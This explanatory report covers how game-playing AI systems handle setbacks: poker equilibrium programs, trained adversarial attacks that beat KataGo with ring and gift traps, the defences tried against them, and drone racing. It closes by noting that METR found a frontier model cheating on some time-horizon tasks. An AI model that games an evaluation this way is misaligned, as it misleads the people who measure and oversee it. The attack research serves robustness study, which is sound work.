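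Later work suggests that AlphaStar's exploiters still missed some weaknesses. *A Robust and Opponent-Aware League Training Method for StarCraft II* gives each exploiter a particular goal and reports that this makes them much better at finding flaws in both the main agent and the league as a whole. According to DeepMind, MaNa also said that a professional could still spot some of the final AlphaStar's weaknesses.

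The league's tests also don't separate avoiding setbacks from recovering from them. Main agents became harder to beat, which could mean that they fell behind less often, came back more often, or both. An agent that learns to stop every rush gets little practice at playing on after losing half its workers to one.

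## Poker programs, bad luck and limits on losses

AlphaStar's league made its agents harder to exploit by training them against opponents that looked for weaknesses. Poker researchers have addressed exploitability more directly, and their best programs try to play a strategy that no opponent can beat on average. They are robust because they limit losses rather than because they can come back from them.

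Most of this research uses heads-up no-limit Texas hold'em, a two-player game. Each player gets two private cards, and up to five shared cards appear over four rounds of betting. Before the deal, one player must bet a fixed amount called the big blind, and the other must bet half as much. They swap these roles after every hand. All results below are in big blinds per 1,000 hands unless stated otherwise. A player who folds (gives up) every hand loses 750, because they lose one big blind in half the hands and half a big blind in the rest.

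### Strategies that cannot lose on average

A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies, one per player, in which nobody can do better by changing only their own. Two-player poker is zero-sum, meaning that one player wins exactly what the other loses. Suppose equilibrium play wins an average of *v* per hand in the first seat and therefore loses *v* in the second. If some other strategy in the second seat could hold the first player's equilibrium strategy below *v*, the second player would gain by switching to it, and the original pair would not be an equilibrium. So the equilibrium strategy wins at least *v* on average in the first seat, and by the same reasoning it loses at most *v* in the second. Over both seats, it averages zero or better against any opponent.

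Brown and Sandholm (2017), in *Safe and Nested Subgame Solving for Imperfect-Information Games*, illustrate this with a game called Coin Toss. Player 1 sees how a coin lands, then either sells it or asks player 2 to guess the side. Selling earns player 1 $0.50 for heads and loses $0.50 for tails. If player 2 guesses, player 1 wins $1 for a wrong guess and loses $1 for a right one. If player 2 always guesses heads, player 1 can average $0.75 by selling heads and asking for a guess on tails. If player 2 always guesses tails, player 1 can average $0.25. But if player 2 guesses heads 25% of the time, asking for a guess is worth the same as selling on either side of the coin, and player 1 averages zero.

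This works even if player 2 notices nothing about player 1. A strategy that is only close to equilibrium has weaker protection of the same kind, because its average loss cannot exceed its exploitability. Brown and Sandholm (2019) suggest in *Superhuman AI for multiplayer poker* that people may have learned to beat the Dota 2 and StarCraft II programs with experience because those programs lacked such a guarantee.

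Equilibrium play provides this protection but wins less than it could against weak opponents, as *Poker Arena* (2026) points out. In rock-paper-scissors, a player who chooses at random only breaks even against someone who always plays rock. In poker, equilibrium play does profit from many mistakes, but it isn't designed to target them. The Leela odds programs take nearly the opposite approach and rely on human errors to win. *AlphaExploitem* (2026) describes a poker program that learns to exploit several types of weak opponent while remaining competitive against equilibrium strategies.

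### How Libratus plans and replans

Heads-up no-limit hold'em has about 10^161 decision points, far too many to compute an equilibrium directly. *Superhuman AI for heads-up no-limit poker* (Brown and Sandholm, 2018) describes how Libratus works around this problem in three stages.

The first stage produces a coarse strategy for the whole game, called the blueprint. Libratus considers only some bet sizes and, in the last two rounds, treats similar hands as identical, which reduces 2.4 billion possibilities in the final round to 1.25 million groups. It then plays this simplified game against itself. After each simulated hand, it works out how much better or worse the alternatives would have done, and it becomes more likely to choose actions that would have done better in earlier hands. Its average strategy gradually approaches an equilibrium of the simplified game.

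The second stage happens during a hand. When play reaches the third betting round, or sooner if little of the hand remains, Libratus builds a more detailed model of the rest of the hand and solves it. A chess program can analyze the rest of a game without considering how the position arose, but in poker the right strategy also depends on options that the opponent has already passed up. If selling in Coin Toss earned $0.50 for tails and cost $0.50 for heads, player 2 should guess heads 75% of the time instead of 25%, even though the guessing part of the game would be the same.

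As a shortcut, the program can assume that the opponent has followed the blueprint so far, but an opponent can exploit that assumption by playing differently. In the safe method, the program works out, for every hand the opponent might hold, the most that the opponent could win from this point against the blueprint. It then adds an imaginary choice to the game, in which the opponent looks at their cards and either takes that amount or plays on.

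This can't raise exploitability. If the program stuck to the blueprint, playing on would never be worth more to the opponent than taking the amount offered for each hand. A solution to the enlarged game must therefore hold the opponent to the average of those amounts. If the solution let the opponent win more by playing on with, say, a pair of kings, the opponent could play on with kings, take the offer with every other hand and beat that average, which is a contradiction. So no hand becomes more valuable to the opponent under the new strategy, and the opponent gains nothing by steering the game towards this situation.

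Libratus uses a looser version with estimates instead of the exact amounts, because the exact amounts make the program too cautious in practice. Brown and Sandholm prove that if every estimate is within Δ of the true value, the resulting strategy is at most 2Δ more exploitable than the best strategy the program could have reached by changing only those parts of the game. Libratus also uses the unsafe shortcut once per hand, when it first reaches the third round, because the shortcut often works well.

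Tests on smaller games, where researchers can calculate exploitability exactly, show both the appeal of the shortcut and the danger:

| Game | Blueprint only | Unsafe solving | Safe solving |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Two-round hold'em, large version | 41 | 397 | 10 |
| Three-round hold'em | 346 | 79 | 73 |

Replanning also helps programs respond to unexpected bets. Earlier programs treated an unfamiliar bet as the nearest size they knew, so a bet of $150 might count as $100. In another small game, this rounding left a program exploitable for 1,465, and computing a new response to the actual bet reduced that to 119. Brown and Sandholm say that the makers of DeepStack, another poker program, independently developed a similar method. In an online experiment, DeepStack beat professionals who did not specialize in the two-player game.

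The third stage ran overnight during Libratus's match against professionals. In the first two rounds, Libratus mostly followed the blueprint and still rounded unfamiliar bets to sizes the blueprint covered. Each night it looked for first-round bet sizes that its opponents used often and that were far from any the blueprint covered, then computed proper responses to about three of them. In Carnegie Mellon University's *Carnegie Mellon Artificial Intelligence Beats Top Poker Pros*, Tuomas Sandholm, one of Libratus's two creators, contrasted this with the usual practice of learning to exploit an opponent's weaknesses. The repairs work against any opponent and don't depend on who has been winning, so a run of bad cards could not cause Libratus to abandon a sound strategy.

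### The 2017 match

Libratus played four specialists, Jason Les, Dong Kim, Daniel McAulay and Jimmy Chou, for 20 days and 120,000 hands in January 2017. It won by $1,766,250 in chips, or 147 big blinds per 1,000 hands. If the hands were independent, the p-value is 0.0002. The lead changed as follows, according to Business Insider's *Humanity is making a comeback against AI in the ultimate poker showdown*, SCMP, Spice and Allen (2017), in *CMU Artificial Intelligence Is Tough Poker Player*, and Aupperlee (2017), in *No bluff*:

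| End of day | Libratus's lead |
| --- | --- |
| 1 | $82,000 |
| 3 | $193,000 |
| 4 | $151,000 |
| 6 | $51,000 |
| 9 | $459,000 |
| 10 | $677,000 |
| 19 | about $1,560,000 |
| 20 | $1,766,250 |

The press reported that the professionals won on days 4 and 6. Libratus's lead shrank and then grew again, but the professionals never led as a team, so Libratus never had to come from behind.

After day 6, the humans decided to reraise with every hand because they believed a particular bet size worked well against Libratus. Engadget's *How an AI took down four world-class poker pros* (2017) reports that the plan backfired, though Les and Kim said they were also unlucky. Some of the players suspected Libratus was adapting to each of them individually. It mostly wasn't, but they had no good way to check, because they didn't have the software they were used to online, which displays statistics about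 an opponent. Without it, McAulay said, "you don't know if you're being paranoid or not".

### Telling bad luck from mistakes

A good player can lose for a long time without making a mistake. Suppose a player has an edge of 0.05 big blinds per hand, and the result of a single hand has a standard deviation of 10. After *n* hands, the player expects to be ahead by 0.05*n*, with a standard deviation of 10√*n*. The chance of being behind falls slowly:

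| Hands played | Chance of being behind |
| --- | --- |
| 100 | 48% |
| 1,000 | 44% |
| 10,000 | 31% |
| 40,000 | 16% |
| 160,000 | 2% |

The p-value from the Libratus match implies a standard deviation of about 14 big blinds per hand. Given that much variation, a player with a constant edge of 0.147 big blinds per hand would lose on about four days out of 20 through luck alone, so luck is enough to explain the humans' wins on days 4 and 6. The humans may still have found real weaknesses, since Les said they had needed time to study the program, but two good days are too little evidence to tell.

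Luck evened out in this match partly because the organisers reset both stacks to $20,000, or 200 big blinds, before every hand. The player in the table above has about a one in 40 chance of being down more than 1,460 big blinds after 10,000 hands. That loss is over seven full stacks, but both players would still start the next hand with equal stacks.

The chip resets protected Libratus more completely than they protected the humans, whose earlier losses could still affect their later play. Kim told Engadget that late in the match he was upset, played badly and made a lot of big mistakes. Aupperlee reported that the professionals also sometimes played for 12 hours a day and then studied the hands at night.

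In a tournament, a player who runs out of chips is eliminated. If the player with the 0.05 edge had only 200 big blinds and could never add more, the chance of eventually going broke would be about 80%, according to a standard approximation to gambler's ruin. With 3,000 big blinds, it would be about 5%.

A single irreversible bet is worse still. If an even-money bet wins 80% of the time, someone who makes it 100 times with small stakes is almost certain to profit, but someone who stakes everything on it once has a 20% chance of ruin. An equilibrium strategy limits the average loss, so it offers little protection when there is only one trial and no way to recover from losing it.

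### Six players and no guarantee

The argument for equilibrium play no longer holds with more than two players. In a two-player game, an opponent who departs from equilibrium can't hurt the program, because the program gains whatever the opponent loses. At a table of six, one player's odd choices may cost a second player money and benefit a third.

The players may also choose equilibria that don't fit together. Brown and Sandholm illustrate this with the Lemonade Stand Game, in which each player picks a point on a ring and wants to be far from the others. Any even spacing is an equilibrium, so there are infinitely many. If three players each work out a different equilibrium and take their own place in it, two of them could end up side by side.

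Brown and Sandholm therefore aimed only to build a program that beat strong humans. Pluribus, like Libratus, starts from a blueprint and searches for a better strategy during play. Its search lets each player choose among four ways of playing the rest of the hand: the blueprint, or versions of it that fold, call or raise more often. This discourages plans that work against only one style of opponent, because they score badly. Before acting, Pluribus also works out what it would do with every hand it could hold, so that its bets don't give away its actual cards.

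In the main test, Pluribus played 10,000 hands over 12 days against five professionals at a time, from a pool of 13. It won 48 big blinds per 1,000 hands, with a standard error of 25 and a p-value of 0.028. This is good evidence that Pluribus was ahead, but the margin is very uncertain: two standard errors either side of the estimate gives a range of about −2 to 98. The researchers needed a statistical method that removes much of the luck from the results to get even this precision. The standard error implies a standard deviation of 2.5 big blinds per hand. If it had been 10, they would have needed 16 times as many hands for the same precision.

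Pluribus did not adapt to its opponents, who could track each player's habits because the aliases were fixed. Brown and Sandholm take its fairly steady results as a sign that the humans found no weakness they could exploit. But no theorem rules out such a weakness, and the humans had only 12 days to look for one.

### Strong programs with large holes

A program that aims for an equilibrium may not get close to one. Lisý and Bowling (2016), in *Equilibrium Approximation Quality of Current No-Limit Poker Bots*, tested four leading programs from before Libratus, including those that finished second and third in the 2016 computer poker championship. All four played the full game with a strategy computed for a simplified version. Matches between that year's top three were close, with margins under 24 big blinds per 1,000 hands.

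The test, called local best response, plays against a program while having access to its strategy. It starts by treating every hand the program could hold as equally likely. After each of the program's actions, it updates these probabilities based on how often the program would take that action with each hand. It then picks the bet with the best expected result, using the crude assumption that nobody will bet again. A perfect opponent would do at least as well, so the test's winnings are a lower bound on exploitability.

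| Program | Loss if the tester can only fold or call | Loss with 56 bet sizes in the last two rounds |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Hyperborean 2013 | 1,048 | 5,062 |
| Hyperborean 2014 | 721 | 4,675 |
| Slumbot 2016 | 522 | 3,763 |
| Act1 2016 | 407 | 3,302 |

Every program lost more than four times what it would have lost by folding every hand. Most of the losses came from treating different cards as identical. The programs had played each other closely without exposing these weaknesses, presumably because they had similar ones or did not search for each other's. Act1 was the least exploitable of the four, yet Slumbot had beaten it in the championship.

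These figures overstate what a human could win, because a human can't look up what a program would do with every possible hand. The test can also miss weaknesses. When the researchers limited the test to a few bet sizes, it lost 536 to a program that a perfect opponent using the same bet sizes would have beaten by 90.

Lisý and Bowling did not test Libratus, and Brown and Sandholm measured exploitability only in small games. Libratus's blueprint alone was about level with Baby Tartanian8, the 2016 champion, losing by 8 with a margin of error of 15. With replanning, Libratus won by 63, give or take 28. Replanning should also have closed many of the gaps that Lisý and Bowling found, since it treats each hand separately, but nobody has published a measurement of Libratus's exploitability in the full game. A change that improves a program's match results can also make it more exploitable. Brown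 and Sandholm note that removing a program's rarely used actions tends to improve its results against opponents that don't adapt, while making it more predictable.

### Newer programs and other hidden-information games

Language models have been slower to master equilibrium play. *How Far Are LLMs from Professional Poker Players?* (2026) tested eight models, including GPT-4o and o4-mini, on two simple forms of poker. An equilibrium-finding program beat all of them, although some of the larger models were competitive with programs that did not aim for equilibrium. Those models are well out of date. *PokerSkill* (2026) argues that language models can play at expert level without training or solvers. *GTO Wizard Benchmark* (2026) offers a public test of two-player no-limit hold'em against a program that has beaten Slumbot.

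Other games with hidden information don't reset after every hand, so they test whether a program can win while its losses accumulate. In *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning*, Straka, Lisý and Schmid (2026) trained a program for a strategy game in which players can't see the whole map. It beat the two strongest humans by 189 games to 67 and 32 to 18. Although it was clearly better than both, it lost 26% of the games against one and 36% against the other. A plan that depended on winning one particular game would have failed about that often.

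Stratego is a board game in which each player secretly arranges 40 pieces and loses captured pieces for good. There are more than 10^33 possible arrangements, compared with 1,326 possible private hands in hold'em, so the methods behind Libratus are impractical for Stratego. In *Scalable Decision Making for Games of Imperfect Information*, Sokota, Vinitsky and colleagues (2025) built Ataraxos, a program that instead learns by self-play, guesses the hidden pieces and uses those guesses to search for a move. In 20 games against Pim Niemeijer, the most successful Stratego player ever, it won 15, drew 4 and lost 1.

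The researchers spread the games over three weeks and told Niemeijer that Ataraxos would not adapt, so any weakness Niemeijer found could be used repeatedly. A former world champion considered this a large handicap for the program. Ataraxos also won 38 of 40 games against visitors to the 2025 world championship. However, it estimates the hidden pieces as if its opponent played the way it does, an assumption similar to the one behind unsafe solving in poker. Twenty games against one expert are a much weaker search for flaws than Lisý and Bowling's test, which had full access to each program's strategy and played 100,000 hands in each configuration.

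## Opponents trained to find a program's weaknesses

Lisý and Bowling used a simple rule for choosing bets to measure the weaknesses of poker programs. No comparable rule exists for Go, so Wang and colleagues trained a neural network to look for weaknesses in KataGo. Their results are the strongest evidence that a program can beat every human and still have a serious weakness.

### How the attacker learned

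KataGo learns by playing against itself. The adversarial policy, or attacker, learned by playing against a copy of KataGo that had stopped learning. It trained only on its own moves, because training on KataGo's moves as well would have taught it to imitate KataGo.

The attacker also used a different kind of tree search. A normal Go program's search chooses the opponent's moves the same way it chooses its own. The attacker's search used KataGo's own network to predict KataGo's replies, so if KataGo tended to ignore a certain threat, the attacker's plans could rely on that. Wang and colleagues let the attacker run KataGo's network on any position but not see its weights. Anyone who can run a copy of a program has at least that much access.

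The attacker started against an early, weak version of KataGo without search, because it would have learned slowly if it had lost every game. Whenever it won often enough, it moved on to a stronger version, and later to versions that searched more, up to about 131,000 visits per move.

The first attacker exploited something close to a loophole in the scoring rules. A game of Go ends when both players pass, and the rules used for computer Go count doomed stones that human players would agree to remove. The attacker got KataGo, playing without search, to pass when the attacker was ahead by that count. KataGo's win estimate after its last move was above 99.5%, but it won only 1.2% of these games. The researchers then added a rule that stopped KataGo from passing too early, and the attacker lost all of its next 1,000 games. A new attacker trained against the repaired program found a much more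 serious weakness.

### The cyclic attack, move by move

In Go, a group of connected stones survives as long as it touches at least one empty point, called a liberty. The opponent captures the whole group by filling its last liberty. In the cyclic attack, KataGo builds a ring of stones around a small enemy group, and the attacker surrounds the ring from outside.

Wang and colleagues describe a typical game, in which the attacker played White and KataGo played Black with 1,600 visits per move:

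- **Moves 1 to 9:** The attacker plays poor opening moves. KataGo's win estimate is already above 90%, and a strong human in its place would also have a large advantage.
- **Move 20:** The attacker starts a small group that looks dead, meaning that it seems unable to avoid capture. Elsewhere it plays mostly near the edge and leaves the centre to KataGo.
- **Move 74:** The attacker starts to use its "dead" stones to surround KataGo's stones in the top left. Over more than 100 moves, KataGo's stones there join up into a ring.
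- **Move 189:** The attacker closes the last way out. One simple move just before this would have saved the ring and won KataGo the game by a huge margin.
- **Moves 190 to 298:** KataGo plays on with no chance of winning.

The researchers think that even someone who had played Go for only a few months might have found the saving move.

The attacker won 97.3% of 1,000 games against KataGo with 4,096 visits per move, a setting far beyond human strength. It won 82% of 50 games against a million visits and 72% of 50 games against ten million, though with so few games the true win rate against ten million could easily be anywhere from about 58% to 84%. Ten million visits take over an hour per move even on expensive home hardware, so more search is not a practical defence. Training the attacker took about 14% as much computing as training KataGo, and a version with about half that training already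 won 94% of its games against 4,096 visits.

The attacker is otherwise a bad Go player. A novice on the research team beat it, and it had a beginner's rank after more than 2,300 games on a public server.

People can learn the attack too. Kellin Pelrine, a Go expert on the team, studied the attacker's games and then played without computer help against the strongest bot on the server, a version of KataGo someone else had set up. Pelrine won 14 of 15 games, and also won after giving the bot three, five and nine extra stones at the start. A human professional with nine extra stones would almost never lose to any human or machine. Other players have since used the attack against several more of the best Go programs, so it doesn't depend on one exact sequence of moves or a quirk of one network.

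David Wu, KataGo's creator, has suggested an explanation. The network assesses a group's safety by passing information between neighbouring points. In a ring, the information can travel all the way round, so the network may count the same liberties several times and rate the group as very safe. Wang and colleagues found some support for this. When they changed one or two stones to break a ring, many versions of KataGo gave very different evaluations, even though the score and the best moves stayed almost the same. Rings are rare in ordinary games, and KataGo's practice with handicaps and strange openings evidently did not produce enough of them to correct the mistake.

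### Why KataGo noticed too late

In the games it lost, KataGo typically put its chance of winning above 99% until shortly before the attacker captured the ring, often until one move before. By then it was usually too late to save the game. The researchers examined 25 lost games at each of two search levels and found that the last move that could have saved KataGo came, on average, 6.4 moves before the capture at 1,600 visits per move and 8.4 moves before it at ten million.

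AlphaGo was also slow to lower its estimate of its winning chances when it lost to Lee Sedol, but KataGo's error was larger and far more repeatable. KataGo could easily have protected the ring with one move at any time before move 189, but with its estimate above 99%, doing so looked like a waste of a turn.

In the retry model, nearly every setback of this kind is fatal, even though the position remains easy to save for more than 100 moves. Skill at playing from behind doesn't help, because KataGo does not detect the danger until the position is lost.

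More search can help KataGo detect a trap earlier. In ten positions where KataGo had one last chance to win and had missed it with 1,600 visits, it found a winning move in two with 5,000 visits, five with 50,000 and eight with 500,000. But those positions came from games against an attacker that had trained only against KataGo with little search. The fully trained attacker set traps that took longer to work. In five positions from games that this attacker won against KataGo with a million visits, KataGo still chose a losing move with a billion visits.

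KataGo's wins against the attacker were not clearly recoveries either. Wang and colleagues examined ten of these wins and found a ring, or something very close to one, in each. In four games the attacker missed a chance to capture the ring. In the other six KataGo broke out, but usually with moves that would also have made sense for finishing a won game.

An early, much weaker version of KataGo coped better with one form of the attack. Like human beginners, it played many defensive moves when it was far ahead, even when they gained nothing, and some of them happened to save the group. Stronger versions had learned not to waste moves this way, which is sound as long as their estimate of the chance of winning is accurate. Caution that seems unnecessary can protect a player from dangers it has not noticed, and a player that fully trusts its estimate loses that protection.

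### Three attempts at a defence

People can easily understand the attack. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested three defences against it by training new attackers against each one.

The first defense was KataGo's own. In December 2022, Wu began starting about 0.08% of its self-play games from positions with rings, a share that later grew to a few tenths of a percent. Within five months, the original attacker could not win any of 400 games against KataGo with search. But when Wang and colleagues trained the attacker further against the new version, it used a slightly different ring to win 47% of games at 4,096 visits.

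By the end of 2023, KataGo had received more than twice as much of this training. Tseng and colleagues still found another ring attack that worked, and a new attack without a ring, called the gift attack. In the gift attack, KataGo needlessly lets the attacker capture two stones, apparently to capture one in return. A rule against repeating an earlier board position forbids that recapture, so an attacking group that had looked dead survives. A human would avoid the problem by not offering the stones, but KataGo offers them even though it had trained with this rule and its network receives a list of the moves the rule forbids.

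For the second defence, the researchers ran nine rounds of attack and defence. In each round they trained KataGo against the latest attacker, then trained the attacker against the improved KataGo. AlphaStar's exploiters served a similar purpose, but they trained at the same time as their opponents. After each round, KataGo won nearly all its games against the attackers it had already met, as long as it could search a little, but it still lost to new ones.

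The third defence used a different type of network. KataGo used a convolutional network, which processes the board in small neighbourhoods and gradually combines the results. A transformer, the design behind large language models, can relate distant points to each other directly. The researchers trained a transformer from scratch to play Go at a level that *Adversarial policies in Go*, the project's website, calls "just shy of superhuman", but it also misjudged rings. Even the original attacker, which had never played it before, won 2.5% of games when the transformer searched 512 positions per move.

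The table gives the results of attackers trained against each version. The last column covers all of an attacker's training, including any inherited from earlier attackers.

| Defence | Type of attack | Defender's visits per move | Attacker's wins | Attacker's computing as a share of defender's |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | Ring | 4,096 | 97% | 10% |
| None | Ring | 10 million | 72% | 10% |
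| Added positions, to December 2023 | Gift | 512 | 91% | 6% |
| Added positions, to December 2023 | Ring | 4,096 | 65% | 13% |
| Added positions, to December 2023 | Ring | 65,536 | 27% | 13% |
| Added positions, to May 2024 | Ring | 4,096 | 75% | 9% |
| Added positions, to May 2024 | Ring | 65,536 | 56% | 9% |
| Nine rounds | Ring, final attacker | 65,536 | 42% | 26% |
| Nine rounds | Ring, separate attacker | 512 | 81% | 5% |
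| Transformer | Ring | 65,536 | 78% | 467% |

The original attacker's share is 10% here rather than 14% because Tseng and colleagues use a higher estimate of the computing that went into KataGo.

The transformer's attacker used nearly five times as much computing as the transformer, and most of that had gone into learning to beat KataGo. The transformer was also small by KataGo's standards, so the result gives little indication of how much computing an attack on a large transformer would need. It does show that the weakness is not limited to convolutional networks. Tseng and colleagues suspect that self-play causes the weakness, because the opponent makes the same mistakes as the program.

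The defences did make attacks harder. The separate attacker in the table won 81% of games against the nine-round defender at 512 visits but only 4% at 4,096. Another new attacker's win rate fell from 91% to 5% over the same range. The gift attack was also much less effective against more search. A reader commenting on *Beyond the Board*, a shorter account of the research, suggested that the gift attack and one of these ring attacks work by delaying the disaster until just beyond what the network can predict. That would explain why moderate search defeats them but not the best ring attacks.

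Training against attackers also made KataGo weaker in ordinary play. With 4,096 visits each, the original KataGo won 66% of its games against the version that had been through nine rounds of this training, a gap of about 115 Elo points. Nearly a fifth of that version's training games in those rounds were against an attacker that plays like a beginner apart from its one method of attack.

### KataGo in 2025 and 2026

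In 2026 KataGo's developers released a transformer network, which AI Sensei's *Transformers are here* credits with stronger analysis and fewer misreadings in complicated fights. The smaller transformer built by Tseng and colleagues misjudged rings, so the new design alone is no reason to think KataGo now judges them correctly. Finding out would require training a new attacker against it.

KataGo's release notes *Bunch of bugfixes yay, and better Metal for MacOS* (2026) describe an experimental feature from October 2025 that helps when KataGo detects a good move late. If someone analysing a game steps forward until KataGo finds a good move it had overlooked, then steps back to an earlier position, KataGo is now much more likely to find the same move from there. This is useful for studying a finished game, but a player who discovers a problem at move 189 of a real game can't go back to move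 188.

In July 2026 Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked Go player, beat KataGo 2–1 in a match where he started each game with two extra stones. Shin had five hours per game, while KataGo had 20 seconds per move and could not compute during Shin's turns. The extra stones put Shin 18½ points ahead at the start of the last game, with an estimated 99% chance of winning (信報, *AI大戰丨圍棋世一逆轉擊敗AI KataGo 奪逾百萬獎金*, 2026). KataGo won the first game from a similar start, so it did recover against the best human player, but only once.

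The reports mention no ring attack in Shin's other two wins. In the second game, according to 羊城晚报's *韩国棋手申真谞九段，力克人工智能KataGo！* (2026), Shin chose a long, complicated opening that used up much of the board and left KataGo less room to catch up. KataGo regained ground in the middle of the game, and Shin said afterwards that the game had seemed lost at one point, but Shin held on to win by 4½ points.

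The world's best player needed a two-stone head start to beat KataGo by ordinary means, while Pelrine, using the ring attack, could give a KataGo bot a nine-stone head start and still win. The two programs were years apart and ran under different conditions, but no plausible difference in their strength would explain a gap that large.

### Fortresses in chess

Some blind spots are simple enough for people to find without training an attacker. One involves the fortress in chess, a position in which the side with less material has a defence that the other side can't break. For example, the pawns may be locked together across the board with every way through guarded, so a player who is a rook ahead can only move pieces back and forth.

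Stockfish can evaluate such a position as clearly winning for the side with the extra rook. It searches many moves ahead, and the rook is still there at the end of every line, but no line makes progress. The game is a draw once each side has made 50 moves without a capture or a pawn move, which may be too far ahead for the search to reach. A human can often tell at a glance that nothing can get through.

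A fortress usually leaves the stronger side with a draw rather than a loss, so it is a milder failure than the loss of a ring. A program that is well ahead may let a fortress form by locking the pawns or exchanging the one piece that could have broken through, because its estimate of the position stays high either way. If the estimate falls 30 moves later, the program can't unlock the pawns.

Wang and colleagues constructed a somewhat similar position in Go. Black has several separate groups and can always win by following a simple rule: if White plays between two groups, Black connects them at once, and otherwise Black connects any two. But the rule must be followed over a long series of moves, and a single lapse is enough to lose. When KataGo plays both sides, Black loses 40% of the time.

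### What the attacker needed

These attackers had advantages that many real opponents lack. The original ring attacker played about a million training games against KataGo, which could not learn from any of them. It won only 8 of 132 games against Leela Zero and 5 of 142 against ELF OpenGo, two other strong programs that it had never practised against. Those win rates are far below its 97% against KataGo, but they are still remarkable for such a weak player, since the best humans almost never beat these programs.

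Many enthusiasts and professionals played and studied with KataGo after it came out in 2019, but as far as Wang and colleagues know, nobody had exploited rings before the team trained its attacker in 2022. An opponent is therefore unlikely to hit on such an attack by chance. Three years of excellent results against strong players showed almost no sign of a weakness that a novice could have learned to exploit.

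A defender that can learn between games is in a much better position than a fixed one. Over the nine rounds, training the defender took 282 days of computing on a single graphics processor, while training the attackers took 5,114, about 18 times as much. Defending against an attack it has already seen takes the defender relatively little computing. But the defender first has to lose to the attack, or at least find it in practice, and then have time to retrain, which is impossible if the first loss is fatal.

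An opponent with only one attempt, and without a copy of the program or a known weakness to start from, has almost no chance of discovering something like the ring attack, because finding it takes trial and error. An attack developed against a similar program might work 6% of the time, as it did against Leela Zero. At those odds, ten independent attempts would have a 46% chance of at least one success.

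A skilled person who understands why an attack works can do far better than the attacker that discovered it. Pelrine won more than 90% of games against a bot that nobody on the team had set up, and could adjust when the bot did something unexpected. An opponent with a private copy of the program can also practise as often as it likes before its one real attempt, so the original program would first face the attack in the game that counts.

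The opponent still can't be sure that the copy behaves like the program it will face. In February 2024, Wu added positions from the two newest attacks to KataGo's training. By May, the newest ring attack's success rate at 4,096 visits had fallen from 65% to 3%. The gift attack, which had won 91% of games at 512 visits, won none of 200 games.

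## Recovery from errors by AI agents outside board and video games

Outside games, nearly all tests of AI agents record whether the agent completed the task, but hardly any record what it did after something went wrong. Much of the evidence on recovery therefore comes from accounts of failed runs.

### Racing drones

Developers train racing drones by trial and error in a simulation, much as OpenAI trained OpenAI Five. The drones then fly in a real hall, where sensors fail and hitting a gate can end the race. Human pilots steer similar drones by watching video from an onboard camera.

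The drones in *Superhuman Safe and Agile Racing through Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) learned in simulations with several racers at once. Marvin Schaepper, a Swiss champion who raced against them, said that human pilots who fall behind early often take riskier paths to catch up, which makes them more likely to crash. The trained drones flew more steadily whatever the state of the race. Steady flying isn't always an advantage, because a pilot who is almost certain to lose gives up little by taking risks. The comparison covers flying style and safety, not how often either side came back from behind.

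In April 2025, a drone from Delft University of Technology beat three human world champions in a knockout tournament in Abu Dhabi. *MonoRace* (Bahnam, Ferede and colleagues, 2026) reports that the drone finished its first two races in about 17 seconds each, while the humans who won other races took between 19 and 24 seconds. None of the drone's three human opponents finished, and the official results list no finishing time for the drone in the final either. The results don't show why the humans failed to finish, but Schaepper's remark suggests one reason, which is that a pilot who is already seconds behind has a motive to take risks.

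The version of the Delft drone that won a separate time trial completed only five of its seven flights. Both crashes happened because hard manoeuvres and vibration pushed the motion sensor beyond its range, so its readings were wrong and the software misjudged where the drone was. The team added a check that compares the sensor's reading with the acceleration predicted by a model of the drone. If the two differ too much, the software uses the prediction and relies more on the camera. This version completed two of four flights without the check and all three flights with it. Those are tiny samples, but the team also replayed the data from the crashed flights, and the corrected software accurately tracked the drone's path into the gate.

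The check works because it uses a second source of information. KataGo had no such source when it misjudged rings, since its search relied on the same network that had made the mistake. But the engineers, not the drone itself, found the drone's fault by studying crashes, and they had several flights to do it.

Electrical interference also corrupted between 8% and 75% of the drone's camera images in ten recorded flights. The drone completed both laps of the course with half its images corrupted, because its software discards gate positions that don't fit its current estimate and uses the remaining good images. In the worst flight, it travelled more than 25 metres without a usable image, passed through one gate and crashed into the next. This is direct evidence of recovery, but only from faults that the software could detect and work around.

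The Delft drone had no means of detecting other drones. In a race between four autonomous drones, it caught up with slower ones, flew into one of them and came third.

#### What happens after a crash

The best-known earlier result comes from *Champion-level drone racing using deep reinforcement learning* (Kaufmann, Bauersfeld and colleagues, 2023), in which the drone Swift won 15 of 25 races against three human champions, including Schaepper. Four of its ten losses came from collisions with the opponent, four from collisions with a gate, and two from being slower, so collisions may be a bigger weakness for drones than lack of speed.

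The rules let a drone carry on after a crash if it can still fly. Human pilots can hit something at full speed, regain control and complete the course, but Kaufmann and colleagues had not trained Swift to do this. A collision that only delays a human could therefore lose Swift the race. The paper gives no count of human recoveries, so we can't estimate the size of this advantage.

Swift also ignored its opponent and always aimed for the fastest expected time. Kaufmann and colleagues note that this may mean taking too much risk when ahead and too little when behind. Human pilots could slow down once they had a clear lead.

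Swift constantly corrected small errors. It chose each command from its current estimate of its position and speed, so it could adjust after a gust or a slightly wide turn. Older methods that compute a path in advance can match Swift in ideal conditions, but Kaufmann and colleagues found that the performance of these methods collapses when the sensors or the drone don't behave as assumed. Swift could recover from small disturbances like those it met in training, which is quite different from recovering after a collision.

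Swift could also fail when the lighting changed, because its vision system relied on the track looking as it had in training. *On Your Own* (2025) reports that a later drone raced at a professional level in varying light and without external tracking equipment. But crashes in head-to-head races showed that this drone was consistent "even to a fault", while the human pilot adapted better.

Training may supply some of the missing skill. Bahnam and colleagues started most of their networks' practice flights from random positions throughout the hall instead of the starting line. The simulated runners that failed after taking over from other agents had no such practice. However, none of the drone results above measure how often a drone keeps flying after hitting something.

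### Time horizons

Language models now work as agents that write code, run it, read the error messages and try again. The most widely cited measure of how long a task they can handle comes from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines an agent's 50% time horizon as the length of task it has a 50% chance of completing, measured by how long the task takes a human expert. The agent is often several times faster than the expert.

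The newest agents are near the limit of what this test can measure. METR considers results above 16 hours unreliable, and only five of its 228 tasks take humans that long, according to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*. In June 2026, METR could not settle on a figure for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol because the model cheated on some tasks. The model's horizon was about 11 hours if cheating counted as failure, 71 hours if METR left those runs out, and more than 270 hours if cheating counted as success.

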